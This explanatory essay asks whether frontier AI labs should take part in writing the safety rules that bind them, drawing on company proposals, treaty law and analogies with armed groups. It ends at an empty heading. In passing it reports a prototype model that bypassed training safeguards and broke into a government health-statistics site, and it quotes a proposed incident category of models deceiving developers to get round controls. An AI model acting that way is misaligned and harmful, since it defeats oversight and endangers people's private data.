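# Whether AI labs should take part in writing the safety rules that bind them

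## What it means for a lab to take part in writing a rule

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind. For most of their history, they decided for themselves how to test their models and when to release them. Governments have now begun to make rules on both. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. Jonathan Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer who has surveyed these laws, also lists several bipartisan bills in Congress that have not become law.

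AI labs want a say in how they are regulated. Within five weeks in mid-2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed plan for regulating frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It is hard to argue about whether labs should help write the rules that bind them, partly because "taking part" can mean anything from sending a letter to an agency to holding a seat on the board that settles the text. The kind of rule being written also matters.

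### The kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Who formally adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by signing and ratifying | The states that join; companies mostly feel it through the national law that carries it out |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone it covers within the state's jurisdiction, willing or not |
| Agency regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gave it | The companies that the statute lets the agency reach |
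| Code of practice (as in the EU) | Public authorities, who assess and approve the text | Providers that choose to follow it; the rest must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties |
| Technical standard | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization | Nobody, until a law, a contract or a large buyer demands it |
| Voluntary accord | Whoever signs it, as with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The signatories, often with only their reputation at stake |

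The middle column doesn't show who drafted the rules. A legislature can pass a law that a company wrote, and a standards body may consist largely of company engineers.

Rules also move from one row to another. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes American expectations of AI developers becoming firmer through agencies, government purchasing, standards and state law, mostly outside Congress. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a deliberate move of this kind. Labs would begin by voluntarily submitting models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, labs would have to pass them to sell in the United States. A lab that helped design the voluntary test would then have helped write the law, even if no one had planned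 that.

### Eight degrees of participation

A duty to report serious incidents within a fixed time can illustrate the differences. It may be the easiest of the proposed rules to agree on. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), an account of a panel of four scholars, names transparency and incident reporting as the most likely areas for early consensus. Suppose a government circulates a draft rule requiring developers to report any serious incident to a regulator within three days after it happens.

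The weakest form of participation is submitting comments. For example, a lab might tell officials that three days is too short to find out whether a model misbehaved or a person misused it, and ask for fifteen. If officials aren't persuaded, the lab can do nothing more within the procedure.

A lab that takes part as an observer sits in the room while others draft the rule. It cannot change the text, but it learns early that the drafters favour three days, and why, which gives it time to prepare its systems or complain to a minister.

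Advisers have more opportunity to influence a rule, because officials come to them with questions. An official might ask how quickly labs notice that a model has escaped its test environment, and the labs hold the logs needed to answer. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told the panel that only people with access to large amounts of computing power can do the research needed to hold labs accountable, a situation he called "tokenocracy". If nobody else can check an adviser's answer, the adviser may in effect choose the number of days in the rule without drafting any of it.

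With a drafting seat, the lab can propose wording, and small words matter here. Changing "within three days of its happening" to "within three days of its discovery" could loosen the rule more than changing three to fifteen. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) offered governments language of exactly this kind. A developer would have 15 days, counted from when it discovers a "critical safety incident" or learns facts that would give it reason to believe one has occurred. Four things would qualify:

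- somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or maliciously alters them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

An incident from 2026 shows why the wording of that list matters. In June, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and broke into a section of an Australian government health-statistics site that held private files. OpenAI alerted the government only in September, by messaging a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Nobody stole weights or was hurt, so under Anthropic's wording OpenAI would probably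 have had no duty to report the break-in unless it concluded that the model had deceived it in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic published its list before the case became public, so there is no reason to think it chose the wording to exclude such incidents. The wording still leaves a gap, though an official without a lab's experience might have left a different one.

How much influence a lab's vote has depends on who else is on the board. On a board of nine, one lab cannot win a vote for fifteen days alone, but four labs need only one other member to vote with them. Google proposes a regulatory body with a board made up of independent directors and industry representatives, but does not specify the proportions. Hassabis asks for a majority of independents.

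A lab with a veto doesn't need allies. It can reject every text that gives it less than fifteen days, so the other members must offer it something in return for its agreement, perhaps a narrower definition of "serious". If every lab has a veto, the rule can be no stricter than the lab that wants the weakest rule will accept.

Signing as a party goes further in one respect, because the rule binds the lab only if the lab agrees to it. A company that dislikes three days can refuse to sign, and the text then binds only the companies that signed. How free such consent is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Emil Michael, vice-chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably again use export controls against a company that does not "cooperate". The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes this as possible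 jawboning, meaning official pressure that extracts agreement without a legal order. A signature obtained through such pressure is weak evidence that the company had much say in the text.

The last form of participation is writing the rule alone. A lab that promises in its own safety policy to notify governments "promptly" also decides what "promptly" means, and can rewrite the policy a month later. A state can give such a policy legal force. Anthropic's and Google's proposals would both require each developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both would also prescribe what the framework must cover, which in Google's proposal includes a plan for responding to critical incidents. Anthropic's proposal would set the reporting deadline separately.

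These degrees are ordered by formal power, which may not match actual influence. A trusted adviser may shape a rule more than a member who always loses the vote. A lab can also influence a rule before drafting starts. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises this objection to Google's policy paper, which proposes a special regulator only for frontier models and would leave everyday AI products largely to existing law. If legislators accept that division, the people who draft the incident rule may never discuss whether a chatbot's harm to a teenager should count as an incident.

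### Being heard, holding the pen, giving consent

People who say that labs should be "at the table" may be making any of three claims. The first is that labs should be heard because they know things that rule-makers need to know. Comments and advice are enough for that. The second is that labs should write the rule themselves, which requires a reason to think that officials would write a worse text than the labs even after hearing them out. The third and strongest is that a rule should not bind a lab without its consent. Superior knowledge cannot justify this, since the best-informed member of a group may still have to obey the majority. The claim would need an argument about rights or legitimacy, and if that argument succeeded, no statute could bind a company without its consent.

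People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, only a lab could say how long an investigation takes, which is a good reason to ask the lab but does little to justify letting it choose the deadline.

The usual objection to all three is regulatory capture, which means steering a rule or a regulator towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. A change that gives the labs what they asked for is not capture if the public is no worse off. This could be true if the drafters extend a reporting deadline from three days to fifteen because early reports turn out to be mostly wrong. If they extend it so that bad news won't spoil a product launch, that is capture, even though the wording of the rule is the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from the final text or the list of participants whether capture took place.

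A strict rule can also favour the labs that helped write it. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security staff that a complex certification process would require, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues more bluntly that the regulation Anthropic's chief executive favours would strangle young competitors. The published proposals partly address this concern. The duties Anthropic proposes would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. But the thresholds could change, because Anthropic expects that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It wants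 an agency to review the criteria every year with input from industry and others, so small developers have reason to care who gives that input.

### What the companies ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the public positions of five companies for the magazine Tech Policy Press in November. It drew on policy papers and executives' essays, which show what the companies say they want. They may lobby for different things in private.

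Google asks most openly for a role in writing the rules. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The proposal draws partly on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Google says such organisations write and enforce binding rules for their members, subject to a government agency's "ultimate veto". Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to the FARO that it had followed its own published framework. Auditors would at first check much the same thing, and their final reports would go to the FARO in confidence.

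Anthropic wants government to have more power. Pielemeier and colleagues report that it calls for an agency with the power to test frontier models and block a release, and Axios reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with that power from the first day. The company's own framework is more tentative. It lists several options, one of which would let the agency act only by going to court, and says policymakers could begin with something lighter. Anthropic also opposes preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, unless the federal regime is at least as strong as its own proposals. Under those proposals, industry would mostly be consulted, though Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set the standards for independent evaluators together.

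OpenAI wants to build up an existing federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the government's main AI tester, but it doesn't address whether the center should be able to halt a release. It wants every state law to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting, and it treats these laws as steps towards a national standard. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately proposed an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

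Microsoft's entry in the comparison is based largely on a 2023 paper, so it is a weaker guide to what the company wants now. In that paper, Microsoft asked for a new regulator to license both powerful models and the data centres that train them. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead. It would rather companies gave the government partly trained models, and lent it technical staff, during training. This would be a form of participation, because the officials judging a model would rely on people lent by its maker, but it is missing from the usual list of procedures.

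None of the five positions, as Pielemeier and colleagues describe them, gives companies a veto over the law itself. The large labs disagree instead about who drafts the rules and who can stop a release.

### Rivals and critics

Some smaller developers object to the largest labs defining the rules for everyone. One is Cohere, a Canadian company that releases open-weight models (ones that anybody can download and run). Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in September that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He saw a red flag in Amodei's request that the government loosen antitrust law so that labs could work together on safety. Cohere competes with those labs, so it has as plain an interest in the rules as they do. Gomez did not ask for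 industry to be shut out, and said solutions would come from the public and government in consultation with it.

Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, argues in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that democracies cannot outsource the defence of their values to companies and must build institutions and laws that make such reliance unnecessary. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a few private firms are already writing the rules of a new system through which citizens read and decide, and that citizens have no part in it. Keeping labs out of drafting safety rules would not change that.

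Others would keep the companies involved but include other groups too. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society represented, along with the creators and users whom AI affects. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* argues for accepting the labs' offer to work on standards, provided that governments can enforce the result.

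### Australia decides first and consults on the detail

Australia's government, by contrast, sets the duties itself and leaves companies to argue about definitions. *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced national AI standards that the government expected to put into law early in 2027. A public consultation followed, with submissions open until 9 October. *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*, in International Business Times Australia, describes a draft that required companies that train advanced models inside Australia to report incidents.

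Then the OpenAI break-in became public. On 10 November the government said it would set mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, and would create a regulator that could impose significant penalties. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards as the technology changes. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the break-in. One was to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by a model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

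No lab had a vote on any of this. But the announcement had no draft bill, and Piper Alderman's list of open questions covers most of what would decide how the reporting duty works: which companies count as frontier developers, what an "incident" is, how fast "rapidly" is, and how large the penalties are. A company with only the lowest degree of participation can still try to influence each answer.

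A lab can also try to influence how regulators use the reports it gives them. A parliamentary committee recommended in its final report that regulators should not be able to penalise companies on the basis of mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The committee also asked for clear reporting deadlines and for evaluators inside the labs with "employee-like access". These were still recommendations when Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) appeared on 2 December, and the number of days for reporting had not been set.

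## How international law binds those who never agreed

Australia's planned law will bind AI companies whether or not they agree to it, as any statute does. Treaties seem to work differently, because a state can choose not to join one. If governments agreed on an AI safety treaty, a lab might ask for the same choice.

### States can refuse a treaty, but companies cannot

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* governs how states make and apply treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state (one that is not a party) without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to create because Article 36 presumes that the third state consents until it indicates otherwise.

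If France and Japan agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, Brazil would have no duty to limit its own, because states are legally equal. No legislature stands above them, and if two states could bind a third, they would in effect be legislating for it. Similarly, under contract law, two neighbours cannot sign an agreement that makes a third pay for their fence.

The rule, as written, protects only states. A second Vienna convention, from 1986, extended it to international organisations in much the same words, according to the legal commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025). Neither convention extends it to companies. A lab in Paris could not use Article 34 to escape the treaty between France and Japan, because the lab is a company inside a state that consented, not a third state.

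The lab could still argue that the principle behind the rule should apply to it. International lawyers have already debated the same point about armed groups.

### Why treaties bind rebel groups

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share an article, known as Common Article 3, that sets minimum standards for civil wars. It applies to "each Party to the conflict", so it covers rebels as well as governments. Rebels did not sign the conventions. Lawyers now generally agree that the article binds them anyway, but they disagree about why.

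*The applicability of international humanitarian law to organized armed groups* (Kleffner, 2011) examines five explanations of why that law binds armed groups and finds weaknesses in all of them. The choice among them matters in practice because under some, every treaty the state has ratified applies to the rebels, while under others only a few rules do. Aid workers also need an answer for a commander who asks why he should obey.

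The most common explanation relies on legislative jurisdiction, a state's power to make law for the people under its authority. When a state ratifies a treaty, it accepts obligations on behalf of everyone for whom it can legislate, including those who later take up arms against it. On this view, the same rules bind both the state and the rebels. This also fits the rest of the law, since a treaty can make a defendant's conduct a crime without his consent.

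Rebels can reply that they don't recognise the laws of a state they are fighting to overthrow. In the 1960s the National Liberation Front in Vietnam rejected treaties it had not joined. Kleffner also finds two legal problems with basing jurisdiction on nationality. It doesn't cover a foreign fighter whose own country never ratified the treaty. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia has also treated nationality as partly a matter of allegiance, and rebels have shown that they feel none to the state. Basing jurisdiction on territory solves both problems, because a state can legislate for everyone within its borders. But this still explains only why individual members have duties, while Common Article 3 places duties on the group itself.

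The argument that treaties bind an armed group through its individual members is weaker for duties that make sense only for an organisation. Courts have long punished individuals for war crimes, so the law of war clearly binds people directly. But Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions forbids punishing anyone without a judgment from a properly constituted court, and a single fighter cannot set up a court.

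Another explanation treats the armed group as a would-be government. If rebels run part of a country and claim to represent it, they take on its obligations too. Kleffner thinks this could persuade a group that wants other governments to recognize it. But many groups never control enough territory for this to apply, and some would rather keep the war going because disorder gives them access to money and resources.

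A UN commission of inquiry on Darfur gave a different reason in 2005. It held that insurgents with enough organisation, stability and territory have international legal personality, meaning they can hold rights and duties under international law. Customary law therefore binds them. It consists of rules that grow out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. This explanation has the advantage of not depending on the enemy government. Its drawback is that custom covers less than the treaties do, so some treaty rules would bind only one side. Kleffner also finds the reasoning circular, because it derives the group's duties from its legal personality, which lawyers infer from those same duties.

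The remaining possible legal basis for binding armed groups is their own consent. They often do agree to rules. Between 2001 and 2011, 41 of them signed pledges on landmines or child soldiers through Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation. Kleffner considers this the best way to get rules obeyed, because a group finds it harder to disown its own promise and can choose rules it is able to keep. But if consent were the legal basis, a group that refused every treaty rule would be bound by none of them.

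Some lawyers have argued, by analogy with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that a treaty binds an armed group only if the group consents. Kleffner doubts that a rule made for relations between states simply carries over to relations between a state and an armed group. If it did, individuals would also have to agree before international criminal law could bind them, which hardly anybody accepts.

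Kleffner doesn't favour a single explanation. He expects courts that judge past crimes to rely on legislative jurisdiction, because it makes all of the state's treaty obligations apply to the group. He advises organisations that want fighters to behave better in future to appeal to the group's own promises and ambitions. Explaining why a rule is valid can be a poor way to persuade people to follow it, which is one reason some scholars would give armed groups a part in making the law.

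### A company is an easier case

Legislative jurisdiction works much better for companies than for rebels. A lab doesn't deny the authority of the state it operates in. It exists because it registered under some state's company law, and it uses the courts to enforce its contracts. National law also already treats a company as a legal person, so a statute can impose a duty on the lab itself, with no need to show that duties on its engineers also bind the lab.

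Critics of the jurisdiction explanation have objected that a treaty may bind nobody inside a country until the legislature has turned it into domestic law, and this objection is more serious for AI labs. Kleffner replies that in some countries treaties take effect in the courts directly, and that the law of war can bind individuals whatever their own state has enacted. That reply is convincing for war crimes because international tribunals can try the people who commit them, but no international tribunal can fine an AI lab for an unsafe training run. In practice a lab's duties will nearly always depend on a national statute, and a state that ratifies a treaty but never legislates leaves its labs unbound by it.

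The other explanations add little in the case of AI labs. A state can prosecute an engineer, but most of the duties in current AI proposals, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents, fall on organisations. Labs do not hold territory or claim to be the next government. No customary rule covers how they should test a model. Consent matters for companies mainly when they sign contracts.

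### Three ways for a treaty to reach a company

Treaties usually bind companies through national statutes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give two American examples in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote regulations to make sure American firms complied. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. In both cases, companies owed duties to the American government under American law, and the government owed its own duties to the other states.

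Some treaties go further and specify which private party must pay for damage. Under the 1969 international convention on oil-pollution liability, revised in 1992, the registered owner of a tanker is liable for a spill even if the owner did nothing wrong, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. Liability is normally capped according to the ship's size. Victims sue in national courts, so enforcement still depends heavily on domestic law, but the treaty determines who is liable. It also requires owners to carry insurance on any ship with more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo. Member states must enforce this for every such ship that enters their ports, wherever it is registered, so an owner can't avoid the insurance by registering in a country outside the treaty unless the ship also stays away from members' ports.

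Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state to sponsor it. The company consents, but roughly as a tenant consents to a standard lease. States adopt the mining regulations and the standard clauses, and a company that dislikes them can decline to mine. The sponsoring state must also take steps to make the company comply. An international AI body could work the same way if it controlled something labs needed, such as access to large clusters of chips.

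A company's signature matters only in the case of the contract, and even there it gives the company no veto over the regulations.

### The Council of Europe lets states choose

The first binding international treaty on AI leaves each state largely free to decide how far the treaty's duties extend to companies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. It requires states to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, reconstructed the negotiations from documents and seven interviews.

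One of the most contentious questions was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, wanted the treaty to apply to companies by default but allow a state to exempt them. The United States wanted to leave companies out unless a state chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

American officials argued that they could not sign anything else. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the Biden administration had to rely on its existing powers, which covered federal agencies and their contractors but not companies' private business. The Commission answered that AI threatens rights whether a ministry or a company uses it. But it could compromise, because the EU's own AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty required, and many EU governments cared more about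 getting many signatures than about having a strict text.

The convention automatically covers AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". For other companies it adopted the opt-in, so each state decides whether and how to apply the obligations. The Commission did secure a requirement that each state explain, on ratifying, how it intends to deal with the risks that private companies create. A separate exemption excludes national security, and on this question the sides were reversed. The United States wanted national-security uses covered, partly because this would make it hard for governments that disregard human rights to join, but the Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree.

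Companies had some access to the talks. Sixty-eight representatives of industry, civil society and academia took part formally and could speak in the plenary sessions. The companies included Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica, and the International Chamber of Commerce also attended. Only the Council's member states could vote, and governments restricted the drafting group to states. Officials cited speed and candour, and said that leaks of negotiating positions had already complicated the talks. The outside representatives received drafts for comment but had little time to read them, and they could not properly consult their own members because the group's documents were confidential.

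Campaign groups protested at being excluded from the drafting group and fought for stronger obligations. They won a requirement that states assess AI's impact on human rights and democracy, along with some wording in the explanatory report. The companies mostly kept quiet. Hoxtell reports that they realised early that the treaty would probably place no new duties on them directly. American companies expected no new regulation from it, and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Industry attendance fell considerably after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023.

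The companies got a treaty they could accept, though they said little and drafted none of it. Excluding companies from the drafting evidently doesn't guarantee a rule that binds them. Calling this capture would go too far, because the limits on what a president can do without Congress offer another explanation for the American position. Companies may have lobbied their governments at home, but Hoxtell's account might not show it, since it is about the negotiations in Strasbourg and only one of the seven interviewees represented the private sector.

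Hoxtell concludes that the gaps for companies and national security will probably make the treaty less effective, although they also made it acceptable to more states. She calls the convention an impressive achievement, criticises its closed drafting as a democratic weakness, and recommends that the EU ratify quickly. When the report appeared in November 2025, the convention had not yet entered into force, which requires five ratifications, including three by Council members. Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump. Europe had given up default coverage of companies largely to bring in the United States, which may never go further than signing.

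### A treaty with two governments in charge

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a far stricter treaty. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The 2025 draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

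Only states can be parties to the proposed treaty. The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shared power more widely, with a vote for every member state and a council of 15. Neither version gives companies a seat. The text requires each state to control the entities "within its jurisdiction", which include labs.

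The 2025 draft does give companies one limited way to influence its rules. It would also ban some research, and a division of the technical body could change what the ban covers in response to requests from researchers or organisations. In the terms used for the incident-reporting rule, a lab could submit comments.

Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments could explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense. International law would then bind that researcher directly, as it already binds war criminals. For companies, the draft relies on national law, and each state would have to pass any laws needed to punish banned research.

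### Following a training cap from treaty to company

Suppose a country ratifies this draft and one of its labs is planning a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations, about what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. That is three times the draft's limit, which is low by current standards. Anthropic's proposed duties for frontier developers start at 10^25 operations, so the draft would make it illegal to train any model large enough to qualify.

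On the day the treaty takes effect for the country, its government takes on a duty to the other parties not to carry out such a run or "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. In most countries the lab would still have no duty that a court could enforce, because nobody has yet named a regulator or set a penalty. If the lab started its run the next morning, the country would be breaching the treaty, but the lab would probably have committed no offence.

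The legislature then passes a statute that bans runs above 10^24 operations, requires a report before any run above 10^22, and sets a fine. The lab's plan is now illegal. The lab can argue in court that the regulator counted the operations wrongly or that the statute violates the constitution, but it can't defend itself by saying it never agreed to the treaty. If it cuts the run to 5 × 10^23 operations, it still needs permission. The government must give the technical body access to the training code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China must visit the site and approve the run in writing.

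The lab would have its ordinary chances to influence the rule through this statute. It could tell legislators that the fine is too high, or ask how to count a run that crashes and restarts. It would have much less influence over the cap itself. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the cap at once for 30 days, and the executive council could then make the change last. A statute that copied the number would soon be out of date. If the statute instead adopted whatever number the technical body set, foreign officials could change the limits on a domestic company without another vote in its country's legislature. The company would then lose its say, as would the politicians who represent its employees and neighbours.

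### When the company moves abroad

If the lab moves its registration, training and staff to a country that never joined the treaty, the home country's ban on runs within its territory no longer applies to it. Under Article 34, the new host country has no duty to impose a cap it never accepted. The lab benefits only indirectly, because no state with a duty to stop it has authority over it. If the host country joined the following year and passed the same statute, the lab would have to stop.

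Few labs could cut ties with their home country so completely. A lab that rents a data centre abroad is still a company of its home country, which can forbid its companies and citizens to exceed the cap anywhere. The choice between nationality and territory, which Kleffner discussed for rebels, matters here because a statute must cover the conduct of domestic companies, not only domestic data centres, to reach what they do abroad. When banned research is split between countries, the draft makes each one responsible for the part within its own jurisdiction, as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third.

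The move might also leave the lab short of chips. Under the draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone in a non-member country. The lab could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor them. A small cluster of its own would give it little computing power. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities in a member country, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

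Member countries could also refuse to let a company sell its models to their citizens unless it respected the cap everywhere, an approach that resembles the insurance rule for tankers. Australia's planned protections would likewise impose a duty as a condition of access to a market. The effect depends on how much the company needs those customers, and a lab backed by a rich government might not need them at all.

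Companies do look for ways to avoid international rules, as seabed mining shows. In 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries held exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority, applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention.

The remaining option is to put pressure on the host country. The draft provides for sanctions and, if they fail, for other action to disrupt the development of superintelligence. Under the third-state rule, the treaty's members can agree among themselves to act against an outsider, but they can't take away its rights, so any use of force would need a separate justification in international law. The UN Security Council could partly solve this problem, because UN members have already agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws barring non-state actors from acquiring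 nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto a similar order on AI.

### Whether consent is still worth having

Under existing law, a safety rule can bind a lab without the lab's agreement. Legislatures routinely bind companies this way, including through statutes that implement treaties. A lab that wants a veto will have to argue that the law should change.

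Governments may still have reason to listen to labs. A company might deserve a hearing out of fairness, which treaty law doesn't address. Kleffner's practical case for consent, that people are more likely to keep promises they made themselves, may also apply to labs, though less strongly. Aid workers seek promises from rebels largely because nobody can fine the rebels. A government can fine a lab if it finds out about a violation. It would probably detect one in a training run at a monitored data centre, but it may depend on the lab to report an incident that appears only in the lab's own logs. The lab's willingness to cooperate then matters much more.

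## Whether those who are bound have a claim to a say

A legislature can bind a lab without asking it, but perhaps it ought to ask. Three arguments of principle support that view.

- The argument from coercion: anyone whom a rule coerces should have a say in making it. A safety law coerces labs, because a regulator can fine them or block a release. Therefore labs should have a say.
- The argument from interests: anyone whose interests a rule touches should have a say in making it. A safety law can cost a lab a product or its lead over a rival. Therefore labs should have a say.
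- The argument from compliance: people obey rules better when they helped to make them. Governments need labs to obey willingly, because officials often can't see what happens inside a lab. Therefore governments should let labs help make the rules.

If either of the first two arguments works, a lab has a claim to a say even when listening to it does the public no good. The compliance argument gives the lab no such claim. It gives the public a reason to grant labs a say, but only if labs would obey the rules better in return.

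International lawyers have already had much of this debate about armed groups, which must obey the law of war but had no vote on it.

### A limited role for armed groups

In *Lawmaking by nonstate actors*, Roberts and Sivakumaran (2012) argue for giving armed groups a limited role in creating the law of war. They acknowledge that states resist sharing their lawmaking powers, especially with groups they regard as illegitimate and dangerous.

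Roberts and Sivakumaran propose a limited role for armed groups. *Participation of armed groups in the development of the law* (Rondeau, 2011) describes their idea of a "hybrid" treaty, in which armed groups could contribute actively to the negotiations but states would make the final decision. They would also count the conduct of armed groups towards customary law, but give it less weight than the conduct of states. Armed groups acting alone could not create a custom or weaken an existing one, according to *The Practice of Non-state Armed Groups and the Formation of Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a book chapter that is sceptical of the whole idea. Under an equivalent of the treaty proposal, an AI lab could help draft the rules but not vote on them.

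Rondeau, a legal adviser at the Canadian Red Cross, gives five reasons for involving armed groups:

- The international community has an interest in it. The UN Secretary-General has said that armed groups will not comply better unless others engage with them systematically.
- The international legal order needs it, because armed groups fill the gap where states are failing, and a system built only around states takes no account of this.
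- The law needs it. A group that helped to make a rule loses an excuse for breaking it and may start to police itself.
- Armed groups need it, since many want recognition as legitimate, and a government would find it harder to treat a group that took part in lawmaking as a band of outlaws.
- Victims need it, because they are safer when every side has committed itself to limits.

Most of these reasons depend on armed groups behaving better as a result, so they are versions of the compliance argument. Some groups have used their exclusion as an excuse, though Rondeau doesn't claim that exclusion releases them from the law. In El Salvador, the rebel FMLN claimed it was entitled to hold up an ambulance carrying a wounded man, because the two sides had no agreement about moving wounded soldiers by road.

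### Status, standards and refusal

Governments worry that a seat at the negotiations would make rebels look like their equals, but they have accepted some of this risk before. Between 1974 and 1977, a diplomatic conference negotiated two additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Rondeau reports that eleven national liberation movements, including the Palestine Liberation Organization, attended as observers without votes. *The Role of Non-State Armed Groups in the Development and Interpretation* (2017) reports that when the movements signed the conference's final act, states added a reservation that the signatures did not affect states' own positions on precedent. Status is a smaller problem for AI labs, because a company already has legal status and a seat could give it at most some extra prestige.

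The worry about lower standards applies more directly to labs. The 2022 chapter cites armed groups in Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Nepal that based their codes of conduct on an instruction of the Chinese People's Liberation Army, which forbade soldiers to hit or swear at people or to mistreat captives. These rules are humane, but they leave out much of what the Geneva Conventions cover, and customary law built on them would protect fewer people.

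Armed groups have sometimes accepted stricter rules than states. The treaty on anti-personnel mines bans those "designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches them. A pledge that many armed groups have signed bans any mine that has this effect, whatever its design. But a humanitarian organisation wrote that pledge, so it shows that groups will accept a strict text, not that they would write one. A better example is the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, which promised to apply a convention on conventional weapons when the convention covered only wars between states.

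The remaining objection is practical. The 2017 chapter accepts that armed groups can help develop the law only if states consent, and finds that states have so far given them little role. ODI, a British think tank, suggests at least consulting the groups and addressing documents to "parties to the conflict", so that groups can endorse them. Rondeau also cites a project by the Geneva Academy, a Swiss research institute, which concluded that it was unrealistic for armed groups to formally draft rules but that former members might be easier to involve. Governments could likewise consult people who have left an AI lab, who know how it works and no longer answer to its management, though some may still own its shares.

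Deciding which armed groups to invite is also hard. There are many, and some soon dissolve, so the groups fighting ten years from now could still say that nobody consulted them. There are far fewer frontier labs, but a company founded after the rule takes effect could make the same complaint.

### Signing a text that somebody else wrote

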